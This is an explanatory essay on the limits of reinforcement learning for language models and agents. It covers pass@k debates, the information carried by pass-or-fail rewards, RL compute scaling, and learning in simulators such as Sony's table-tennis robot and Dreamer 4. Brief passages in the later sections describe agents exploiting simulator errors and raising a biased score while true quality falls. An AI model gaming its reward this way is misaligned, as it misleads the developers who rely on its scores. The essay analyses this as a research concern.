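Researchers at NVIDIA thought that such experiments stopped too early. Their method ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, trains a model for thousands of steps. *Scaling Up RL* describes one such run, which trained a model of 1.5 billion weights on 136,000 tasks from mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The run took about 16,000 hours of processor time. Accuracy in a single attempt rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 in logic puzzles. These gains can't settle the dispute, because both sides agree that RL improves single-attempt accuracy.

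ProRL also plateaued after about 3,000 steps. NVIDIA researchers continued training from that point in two ways (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *BroRL*). With 16 attempts per problem, 535 more steps raised the average mathematics score from 61.7 to 62.0. With 512 attempts, 191 more steps raised it from 61.7 to 63.0. Liu and colleagues conclude that the plateau came from too little exploration and not from a limit of RL itself. They support this with a mathematical analysis of a single update. When the model samples few attempts, an update can lower the probability of correct outputs that were not sampled, and this loss shrinks as the number of attempts grows. The analysis is convincing about the direction of the effect, but a gain of 1.3 points is modest for 32 times as many attempts per problem.

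Bansal and colleagues blame the supervised stage that usually comes before RL. In their experiment, RL after supervised learning raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32, while RL applied directly to the pretrained model raised both. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to pretrained models in their mathematics experiments and still found that the original models did better at high $k$. Part of the disagreement may come from the number of attempts, since 32 is near the low end of the range in which Yue and colleagues saw the curves cross.

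### Why the experiments disagree

The most useful experiments control what the model saw in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained very small models on artificial word problems that needed between 2 and 10 arithmetic operations. On problems of that length, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as sceptics of RL would expect. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, also raised pass@128 on problems longer than any in pretraining, by up to 42%. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right as well as the answer. RL on problems that were much too hard for the model did not bring these gains. Mathematics and programming are common in ordinary pretraining text, which may be why Yue and colleagues saw no new ability in those subjects.

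*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows how sharply the results of RL can depend on whether a model already succeeds occasionally. Qu taught three small models two operations on a string of five digits: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. All three performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined the two, even with 64 attempts at each. After RL on such combinations, two of the models still scored zero, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, reached 48% on average. According to the training records, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before RL, which was apparently enough for it to learn from.

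A little teaching can supply the missing successes. After Qu showed another of the models, Qwen3-1.7B, 100 worked examples of combined operations, it solved 6% of the test problems in one attempt. RL then raised this to 45% and pass@64 from 18% to 48%, so it did more than make already common successes reliable. *Select and Improve* (2026) likewise found that RL could extend a model's skill at combining operations to longer chains, but only if supervised learning had included some combinations. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes the more optimistic argument that RL can build reasoning paths absent from the original model by improving sub-tasks it can already solve.

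Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied the same idea to competition mathematics. In each of three rounds, they found problems the model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, gave it a teacher model's solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied RL. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five models, whereas RL without the teacher lowered it by 0.5. This is good evidence that RL can build on a small number of examples. But the new ideas came from the teacher, and a method that needs a more capable teacher can't by itself improve the best model.

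These experiments suggest that RL can produce abilities that the original model did not show in hundreds of attempts, but that it works badly unless the model occasionally succeeds during training. It also often narrows the range of solutions the model produces. All of the controlled experiments used small models, so they provide little evidence about the limits of what RL can teach the largest ones.

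### How much reliability is worth

Zhang, Lu and colleagues examined where in a solution the gain from RL arises. They had the original Qwen3-4B-Base write the solutions, but wherever its preferred next token differed from the RL-trained model's, they used the trained model's token. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy. The solutions also became almost twice as long, because each replacement changed what the original model wrote next. Just making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% of the gain. The original model could evidently carry out most of the steps but often chose the wrong one at a few important points.

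Such an improvement in reliability matters especially for agents, because it can let them finish long tasks that they almost always failed before, even if no single step is new to them. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any error ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, finishes the task 0.6% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it finishes 61% of the time.

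Reliability matters even more when nobody can check the result. A mathematician with a proof checker can ask a model for 256 proofs and keep one that passes, so rare successes are already useful. But a founder can't try 256 business plans and keep the best. For real-world goals, a method that made a model's rare good plans common would therefore be very valuable, even if it never led to a new kind of plan. GRPO could do this only if something scored the plans during training accurately enough to distinguish the rare good plan from the many that only look good.

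## How much can be learned from one reward?

A pass-or-fail score contains at most one bit of information, so an agent can learn only a little from even a perfectly accurate one. To quantify the sceptic's worry, we can take a real-world task that lasts a year and ends in a single pass-or-fail score, and compare the most an agent could learn from that score with what it learns from pretraining or a board game.

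### The information in a pass or a fail

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Surprising news contains more: learning that an event of probability $p$ has happened provides $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. An agent that passes with probability $p$ therefore gets, on average,

$$H(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

bits per attempt. The maximum is one bit, at a success rate of 50%. At 10%, a pass provides 3.32 bits, but nine attempts in ten fail and provide only 0.15 bits each, so the average is 0.47. At 1% the average is 0.08. It also falls towards zero as the success rate approaches 100%, which makes it slow to turn a good agent into an extremely reliable one.

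A learner that sees the correct answer gets much more information than one that sees only a reward. In the blog post *bits per sample*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of an untrained model completing "The sky is". If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 words, seeing the answer "blue" provides 16.6 bits. A model that guesses at random and finds out only whether it was right gets about 0.0002 bits per guess. The gap closes as the model improves. Self-play mostly avoids such uninformative rewards, because evenly matched players each win about half the time.

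Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, compares RL with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of information for most of pretraining. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit per attempt, and DeepSeek's R1 wrote 12,000 to 23,000 tokens on a typical AIME problem, so RL on such problems provides less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For tasks that take a person more than an hour, Ord guesses that an attempt takes a million tokens or more. RL on those tasks would provide roughly a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same amount of computation. Ord also cites the technology writer Steve Newman's point that a model learning from month-long projects would get only one bit a month.

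Ord notes that these figures are maximums, so a model may learn less from either kind of training, and that a score with more than two levels can contain more than one bit. He adds that some bits are more useful than others. Much of what pretraining teaches is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, but an agent nearly always benefits from knowing whether it succeeded.

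### Ten thousand firms

Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent each run a firm for a year, and each receives a single reward at the end that marks success or failure. Together, the rewards provide at most 10,000 bits of information, and only about 4,700 if one firm in ten succeeds. At 3 bits per token, pretraining provides 10,000 bits in about five pages of text.

AlphaGo Zero's first run produced 4.9 million game results in three days, or about 10,000 every nine minutes. The developer would need 490 years to collect 4.9 million verdicts on firms. AlphaGo Zero also learned from the search it ran before each move.

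The maximum overstates what the verdicts would teach about business, because they also depend on luck. Take the earlier example of two plans that succeed 35% and 30% of the time, and suppose nobody knows which is which. One firm that tries one of the plans provides

$$H(0.325) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(0.35) + H(0.30)\right] \approx 0.002$$

bits about which plan is better. The rest of the information in the verdict is about that firm's luck. All 10,000 firms together could then settle at most about twenty comparisons of this kind. With the standard statistical test, which needs about 1,400 trials of each plan, they would settle three.

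How much an agent learns from each verdict depends on how much the plans' success rates differ. If one plan succeeded 90% of the time and the other 10%, each verdict would provide about half a bit, and a handful of firms would be enough to tell the plans apart. Learning from verdicts is therefore much harder for an agent that has to improve by many small steps, each of which changes the odds slightly, than for one that already comes up with some plans far better than its usual ones.

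### When a few bits are enough

The main reply to Ord relies on this. Ten reliable bits are enough to pick one strategy out of 1,024, and twenty are enough to pick one out of a million. If pretraining has already given a model good strategies, RL only has to select them.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this selection directly by comparing a model with 14 billion weights before and after RL on mathematics, using 240 questions and 16 attempts at each. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Only 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's attempts at the same question. The true share of answers using new strategies may be even lower, since the original model might have used some of those strategies if it had made more attempts.

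The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) tries to explain why RL on a language model can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps, which should be impossible if only the number of bits mattered. It proposes that each bit from RL is about success at the task, while pretraining spreads its information over every word of every text, most of which has nothing to do with the task. As evidence, it notes that a model trained to copy its own successful attempts usually improves less than with RL, even though copying provides a training signal at every token.

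The essay, which describes itself as speculative, accepts that RL still can't teach things that take a great many bits, such as a language from scratch. Developers therefore often add *mid-training*, in which the model learns to predict examples of the behaviour they want, so that it succeeds often enough for RL to begin. The essay also assumes that the bit from each attempt is all signal. That is roughly true for a mathematics problem with a known answer, but not for running a firm, which might fail because of a recession.

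Some practical evidence suggests that RL makes only small changes. *sft v rl* (2025) points out that if training provides few bits, a few extra weights should be able to store them. Developers often freeze the original model and train only a small add-on, called an adapter. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) describes a method that first trains a teacher model without restrictions, then transfers its skill to a student whose changes fit into a few kilobytes. The 10,000 verdicts would fill 1.25 kilobytes, which is not much less. But a small change may still take a lot of feedback to find. Bridgewater's student learns from token-by-token guidance because rewards alone are too sparse.

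### Getting more from each attempt

Common training methods don't even use all the information in pass-or-fail scores. GRPO, for example, learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. If each of eight attempts succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of such a silent group is

$$q^8 + (1-q)^8.$$

| Success rate | Average bits per attempt | Silent groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
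| 50% | 1.00 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 43% |
| 5% | 0.29 | 66% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 92% |

With 10,000 firms in groups of eight and a success rate of 10%, about 4,300 firms would be in groups where every firm failed, and the agent would learn nothing from them. This loss comes from the algorithm, since eight failures are still some evidence against a plan. A method that compared them with results from other tasks could use that evidence.

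Partial credit makes silent groups, in which every attempt gets the same score, rarer because failed attempts can get different scores. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used partial credit to train Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with a trillion weights, on 1,700 programming tasks. An attempt that satisfied 3 of 12 requirements scored 0.25. On tasks that changed existing software, an attempt scored zero if it broke anything that had worked before, so the model could not raise its score by adding new features at the expense of old ones.

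The whole run used about 13,800 attempts, not many more than the 10,000 imagined firms. On DeepSWE, a test in which agents add features to existing software, the success rate rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. On SWE-Marathon, which asks for complete systems that take hours to build, it rose from 1 task in 20 to 5 in 20. So about ten thousand attempts can be enough to improve an agent on long tasks. However, this model was already close to succeeding. Its typical failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. We don't know whether a model's failed firms would also be near misses.

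Another way to learn faster is to estimate the outcome before an episode ends, as AlphaZero does when it assigns a value to a position. If a model could predict after one month which firms were going to fail, the developer could start twelve rounds a year. But the model would have to learn this from firms whose outcomes are already known, or from what people have written about them. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* also reports that, for language models, methods that use value estimates generally do worse than simple methods like GRPO.

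Scoring individual steps raises the limit further. If a judge gave each firm's work a pass or fail on each of 250 working days, the 10,000 firms would yield up to 2.5 million bits a year. Those bits would help only if the judge could tell which days' work contributed to success, and a judge who could do that would already understand a great deal about running firms.

The most promising source of information may be what the agent observes during the year, apart from the reward. As *bits per sample* notes, a founder who starts a second company has learned a lot from the first, and very little of it came from whether the first company succeeded. She has seen which customers complained, which hires worked out and how competitors responded to a price cut. An agent running a firm would see similar things, but present RL methods mostly don't train on them. Mehta and colleagues, for example, excluded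 the output of tools from the training objective, so the model learned which actions to take but not how to predict what the tools would return. The limit of 10,000 bits therefore applies only to what the agent learns from rewards. An agent trained to predict its observations could learn far more from the same year.

### What more computing power buys

We need measurements to know how fast real systems improve, because the information limit alone doesn't determine this, but companies publish few of them. In October 2025, Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts that RL training needs about 10,000 times more computing power, or *compute*, to match the gain from 100 times more *inference*. Inference is the use of a finished model, and more inference usually means letting the model write longer reasoning before it answers.

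In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares two charts that OpenAI published when it announced o1, its first reasoning model. One plots AIME accuracy against RL compute and the other plots it against inference compute, both on a logarithmic horizontal axis that covers a factor of about 100. Over that range, more inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line was roughly half as steep, so a gain that takes 100 times as much inference compute would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute.

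A later chart showed accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold from early o1 training to its successor, o3. If we take the readings literally, going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times as much compute on the first chart and 7,400 times as much on the second. The figure of 10,000 is a rough estimate, since nobody has measured this precisely.

A shortage of bits can explain the shallow slope only if the shortage gets worse during training. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute per bit, the curve on a logarithmic axis would shift to the right and stay just as steep. The shortage can get worse because models learn to write longer answers as training goes on. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, 100 times more compute allows only ten times as many attempts.

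Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, replied to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026). It agrees that, on tasks a model can already solve, extra inference is often a more efficient use of compute than extra RL, and that much of the gain from RL comes through longer reasoning. But it objects that Ord relied on a few data points from charts without absolute numbers, and that better algorithms can make the RL curve much steeper.

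The best public evidence on this comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, whose experiments used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They found that, for a given model and set of training problems, the share of problems solved after compute $C$ follows an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

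Here $R_0$ is the initial success rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and $B$ determines how steep the curve is. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run for a model with eight billion weights, and it closely predicted the next 50,000.

Different training recipes had different ceilings. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Many other changes, such as reordering the problems, mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

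In this formula, Ord's number depends strongly on $B$. Going from a fifth to four fifths of the possible gain takes $16^{1/B}$ times as much compute, which is about 10,000 times with $B = 0.3$ but about 100 times with $B = 0.6$. An algorithm that doubled $B$ would therefore remove the whole disadvantage Ord finds for RL. Epoch AI notes that Khatri and colleagues' recipe had more than twice the slope of standard GRPO. Their experiments were much smaller than the training of o1 and o3, so they don't show that OpenAI's curve has become steeper, but they are a good reason not to treat 10,000 as a constant.

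Khatri and colleagues predicted performance on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, so their results are less helpful for the open world. Cheng and colleagues extended their runs to nearly twice the compute they had used to fit the curves, and tested the models in other fields. The predictions held up well in mathematics but were much less reliable in programming and planning. A smooth curve on mathematics problems is therefore little help in predicting when, or whether, the same training would produce a good business planner.

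Ord and Epoch AI also disagree about the cost of inference. Ord expects future gains to require ever more reasoning, which is expensive because companies pay for it every time they use the model. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold each year. A task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it might cost $500 two years later.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a slower decline. Prices adjusted for model quality fell by about half in a year, and the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used so many more tokens. Both findings can be true, because an old task can get cheaper every year while users pay as much as before for newer models that use more tokens.

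### The forecast of a slowdown

Based on his estimate, Ord expected gains from RL to become expensive soon. Companies used so little RL at first that scaling it up added little to the cost of training. Raising RL compute from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute increases the total by less than a tenth. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in RL makes the whole of training 5.5 times as expensive. A chart from the AI company xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had reached equal amounts of each in July 2025. Ord thought that scaling RL further might bring "another jump or two" in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, after which progress from RL compute would no longer be cheap.

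AI progress did not slow down in 2026. AP (2026) reported in November that, according to an outside assessment, Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate well.

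Public test results suggest the same thing. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of improvement on a general index of capabilities roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Both companies then kept improving at the faster rate. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale RL caused both accelerations and that Anthropic adopted it later.

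Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, an explanation that doesn't require enormous training runs. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic has clarified that this total includes RL. A reply there points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Ord put the pretraining of the models he discussed at around $10^{25}$ operations, so most of the new Claude models used less than ten times as many for all of their training, far from the millionfold increase in RL that he considered infeasible.

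Kaplan also published figures that separate pretraining from what comes after it. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text before RL. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, gives the figures for four OpenAI models.

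| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was much better at predicting text than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index, so learning a few bits per attempt can evidently raise the score more than a large improvement in pretraining. These scores don't settle the argument with Ord. The o-series models also write much longer reasoning, and Ord thinks most of the benefit of RL comes from that. The index doesn't separate the effect of training from that of extra inference, and the models did not all take its tests under the same settings.

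Ord's narrower claim, that simply adding RL compute gives poor returns, could still be right. Kaplan's account fits it, since Anthropic made progress mainly in other ways. But poor returns on compute would not mean that progress as a whole must slow. Progress in pretraining, which Ord believed had stalled, has also picked up again. Radar Digital reports an estimate by METR that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, although progress on measures of capability did not speed up as much.

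Algorithms and compute are also hard to separate. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. A company needs a lot of compute to discover and benefit from such an improvement, even if the gain then counts as algorithmic. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

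Epoch AI suspects that much of the recent algorithmic progress in RL came from better and more varied training tasks, which matters for the sceptic's argument. Developers can write thousands of new programming tasks in a year and have a computer score every attempt within minutes or hours. They have no comparable way to produce new firms, unless a simulation can stand in for the customers, employees and competitors that determine whether a firm succeeds.

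## Can a simulator replace experience of the world?

A simulator is a program that takes a situation and an action and returns what happens next. If developers had an accurate simulator of firms, they could run far more than 10,000 of them without waiting a year for the results. AlphaZero had such a simulator in the rules of chess. Outside board games, simulators are usually approximate, and RL can turn their errors into bad behaviour. An agent may exploit an error. For example, if a simulated ball gains speed whenever it touches the edge of the racket, training will favour hitting it there. An agent may also adapt to an error, for instance by timing its strokes for a ball that slows down more than a real one.

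### A robot that learned table tennis in simulation

Engineers can write a physics simulator by hand when they know the relevant laws. An impressive recent result of this approach is Ace, a table-tennis robot from Sony's AI laboratory, described in *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026). Nine cameras locate the ball 200 times a second, and three other camera systems measure its spin by following the logo printed on it. Every 32 milliseconds, a neural network uses the latest measurements to choose a new target position and speed for each of the robot's eight joints.

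This network learned to return shots entirely in simulation. The simulator calculates the flight of the ball from the equation

$$m\dot{\mathbf v} = -\tfrac12 c_d\,\rho\,\pi r^2\lVert\mathbf v\rVert\,\mathbf v + \tfrac43 c_M\,\rho\,\pi r^3\,\boldsymbol\omega\times\mathbf v + m\mathbf g.$$

The three terms on the right are air resistance, the Magnus force (which makes a spinning ball curve), and gravity. The ball has mass $m$, radius $r$, velocity $\mathbf v$ and spin $\boldsymbol\omega$, and the air has density $\rho$. The coefficients $c_d$ and $c_M$ set the strength of air resistance and the Magnus force. Similar formulas describe how the ball bounces off the table and the racket. A small neural network trained on data from real games corrects the predicted bounce off the racket by 4% on average.

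Each episode is a single shot, which starts when the opponent hits the ball and ends when Ace returns it or fails to. The reward depends on whether Ace misses the ball, hits it but fails to return it, or returns it. A good return earns a higher reward if it has the requested spin or lands in the requested place. The result arrives within about a second, so credit assignment is easier than it would be for a business plan.

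Dürr and colleagues took several precautions against errors in the simulator. They added noise, delays and missing readings to the simulated sensors, and they randomly disturbed the ball after it bounced on the table. A stroke that worked only under the exact simulated physics would often fail in training. They also trained a second network, called a critic, to estimate how well each attempt was going. The critic received the true state of the simulated ball, but the network that controlled the robot received only noisy measurements, as it would on a real court.

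In April 2025 Ace won three of five matches against elite players, who had trained intensively for more than ten years. It lost both matches against professionals, winning one of seven games. It also coped with events that are hard to simulate. When one ball clipped the net, the robot began to change its movement 49 milliseconds later and returned the shot.

Ace then improved quickly. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that between February and April 2026, Ace won at least one match against seven of eight professionals with current or recent world rankings. They included Miyuu Kihara, ranked 26th among women, and Miu Hirano, who had once been fifth. Hirano thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men. Some of these matches were internal assessments without outside umpires. All eight players were also new to Ace, so the results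 don't show how it would fare against an opponent that had learned its weaknesses, as Wang and colleagues' adversary did with KataGo.

The improvement relied on real matches as well as simulation. Bezmalinović reports in *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players* that matches against stronger players revealed that the simulator overestimated air resistance at very high speeds. Such errors matter because, in the equation above, air resistance at 20 metres per second is about six times the ball's weight. If a simulator overestimated it by 10%, the simulated ball would be about 4 cm (the ball's width) behind the real one after 0.15 seconds. Sony AI used match data to update its models of flight, table contact and racket contact.

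Table tennis was possible to simulate because a few numbers describe the ball, its physics is well understood, and a short rally reveals many of the simulator's mistakes. Human opponents were much harder to simulate. Dürr and colleagues had no model of human behaviour, so they couldn't train Ace to win points and trained it to make good returns instead. The simulator represented people only as a collection of incoming shots, drawn partly from recordings. Sony AI later added shots from matches against professionals, and explains that Ace has to play progressively stronger people to collect experience of how they play.

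This is good evidence that a robot can learn superb physical skills in simulation and can beat people without simulating them. But the approach worked because good returns usually win points. For running a company, it is much harder to find a substitute goal that we can calculate without predicting how customers and competitors will react.

### Practice in software

An agent that will work with software can practise on the software itself or on a copy. The copy may behave exactly like the original, so there may be no equivalent of the air-resistance problem. Errors are more likely to come from the scoring and from what the environment leaves out, such as the colleagues who will have to maintain the code.

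Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Game Development as a Verifiable Trajectory Data Engine*, discuss this division in the building of virtual worlds. A game engine, the software that runs a game, can cheaply check whether objects collide or whether a player can reach the exit. It can't decide whether a scene has the right mood. If $R$ is the available score and $Q$ the true quality, Zhou and colleagues write

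$$R - Q = \varepsilon + b,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $b$ is a systematic bias. Noise makes learning slower. Bias is worse, because an agent can raise its score by making the bias larger while the true quality falls. More training then makes the problem worse.

Video games provide practice at a wider range of activities. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) trained a version of Gemini to play commercial 3D games and act in research environments. The agent sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, as a person would. It first learned from recordings of human play, then practised by RL on tasks that a program could check, often by reading messages on the screen. In the games it had trained on, it succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and nearly as often as experienced human players. Without training on game actions, the same Gemini model succeeded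 at only 3.2% of tasks, so its broad knowledge of the world was not enough to play well.

The SIMA Team also tested the agent in games it had not trained on. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, whereas its predecessor managed two. The team then let it practise in ASKA, a Viking survival game. One Gemini model could propose tasks, and another scored videos of the attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent's scores on a fixed set of tasks rose over several rounds of training until all exceeded 50. Nobody had to demonstrate the tasks in ASKA or write a program to check them. The results depend on Gemini's scoring, though the team had adjusted the scoring instructions to match human preferences.

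These environments allow an enormous amount of practice, and the agent learns things it can use in another game. But the games don't contain an economy full of people with their own plans. SIMA 2 could navigate photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, a learned model, but the SIMA Team mentions controlling a real robot only as a future possibility.

### Practice inside a learned model

Genie 3 is a *world model*, which here means a learned model that predicts what will follow from an action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use the term for several different things, including video generators and learned simulators. The main attraction of such a model is that nobody has to write down the laws of the simulated world.

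*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the game during training. An earlier Dreamer agent had learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples, but it needed to practise in the game itself (*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, 2023).

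Training has three phases. In the first, the world model learns to predict the next frames of video from the previous frames and the player's actions. In the second, the agent learns to imitate the players, and a reward model learns to predict when they complete a task. The third phase is RL. Starting from a moment in the recordings, the agent chooses an action, the world model generates the next frame, and the agent chooses again. The reward model scores the simulated play, and a value estimate accounts for the reward that might follow after it ends. The algorithm penalises the agent for straying far from the behaviour it learned by imitation. This helps keep the agent in situations that resemble the recordings, where the world model is more likely to be accurate.

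Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 real, hour-long games. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of them, compared with 11% for an agent that started from a general vision-language model and learned only by imitation. It found diamonds in 0.7%. Experienced people need about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to find a diamond. The agent is therefore far from mastering the game, but practice inside the simulator made it better than imitation alone did, with the largest advantage on the hardest items.

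A person tested Dreamer 4's world model separately by trying to perform 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested, which tended to add large structures that nobody had built. Dreamer 4's model still has obvious errors. It retains only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. An agent that practised long plans in this model could learn to rely on tools that would not be there in the real game.

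Hafner and colleagues trained the agent to imitate stretches of play in which people had succeeded, but they trained the world model on a uniform sample of all the play. A world model trained mainly on successes would predict success too often. This matters for learning from records of real plans, because business records already overrepresent successes, since founders of successful companies are more likely to write memoirs.

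More encouragingly, the world model needed little information about actions. Hafner and colleagues supplied the mouse and keyboard actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours. On one measure of image accuracy, the model's predictions still recovered 85% of the benefit of having all the actions, and on another they recovered 100%. The model could evidently learn most of what it needed from video alone. Online video rarely records exactly what the people in it did, but it might still teach future models a lot about how objects move, though it is less likely to teach them how a board of directors reached its decision.

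### How much data does a simulator need?

Sony needed data from matches to correct its simulator, and Dreamer 4 needed thousands of hours of play. In *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, published in his newsletter Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that realistic simulators in general depend on such data. In a sentence quoted by one of his readers, he calls gathering data "an essential precondition for creating a realistic simulation". If he is right, we can't use simulation to avoid slow and expensive experience of the world.

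Lee is right that a simulator needs data, but it can need very little compared with the amount of practice it makes possible. Once engineers have measured how air slows a table-tennis ball, they can simulate billions of shots with the same equation. So little data is enough because the same law applies to the ball in every match, whether or not anyone has studied it. For each field, then, we need to ask whether it contains regularities like this, which stay the same when an agent starts to act on them.

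Financial markets can be simulated only in part. A trader can test a strategy on last year's prices, and for very small trades the test may be quite accurate. But if a fund wanted to buy a tenth of a company, those prices would not reflect the increase its own purchase would have caused, or the effect of competitors noticing the strategy and copying it. The simulation gets less accurate as the trader becomes more influential. This is a serious problem for training a superintelligence, because its most important plans would change what everyone else does.

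There is even less to check a political simulator against. The United States holds a presidential election every four years, with different candidates and issues each time. Polls and local elections add a lot of data about how people vote, but very little about how they would respond to a kind of campaign that nobody has tried.

Lee's earlier essay, Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, gives another reason why the data may be missing. He cites the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among its participants. Much of it is in private databases or in people's heads. Lee adds that entrepreneurs sell early versions of their products because they can't otherwise find out whether customers want them. This is a good argument against a simulator built from public text alone, but it is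 weaker against a company whose agents already work inside thousands of other firms, if those firms let it use the information its agents encounter.

Language models may be the best available simulators of human reactions, since they have seen so many in pretraining. One of Lee's readers suggests that a model could act as the game master in a role-playing game while another model practises, but acknowledges that the game master might have learned how people behave from fiction. An agent trained to persuade simulated customers will learn whatever persuades the model simulating them. A developer can check simulated conversations against real ones when they are short, but has much less to compare with when simulating a negotiation that lasts a year.

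Searching for the best plan makes these errors more harmful. Suppose a simulator scores 1,000 equally good plans, and its errors are random, with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the plan with the highest score will look about 32 points better than it is. With ten plans, it would look about 15 points better. A more thorough search therefore needs a more accurate simulator or regular tests in the real world.

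### The charge of circularity

The sceptic objected that simulation already requires most of the ability it is meant to train. The reader who suggested the game master makes much the same point, that only an artificial general intelligence could build a simulator good enough to train one.

A simulator doesn't always need the skill that an agent learns in it. For example, a short program can apply the rules of chess perfectly without being able to choose good moves. The objection is much stronger when the simulator has to contain skilled people. A simulator can test whether a negotiating strategy works against an expert only if it responds as the expert would, which requires much of the expert's skill. Self-play can supply a strong opponent, but not necessarily one that behaves like a person.

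Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals that take many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The proof shows how to extract the model by giving the agent goals and observing its choices.

Suppose a lever opens a door with an unknown probability $p$. Before the agent pulls the lever 20 times, we ask it to bet on whether the door will open at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. A competent agent bets on the more likely result. If $p$ is 0.35, it bets on "more than 6" when $k=6$ and "at most 7" when $k=7$. This switch shows that the agent acts as if $p$ were about a third. Repeating this for every action in every state gives a complete model of the environment.

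For the theorem itself, let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and $\hat P$ the estimate extracted from the agent. Suppose the agent can pursue any goal made up of at most $n$ sub-goals, and that its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

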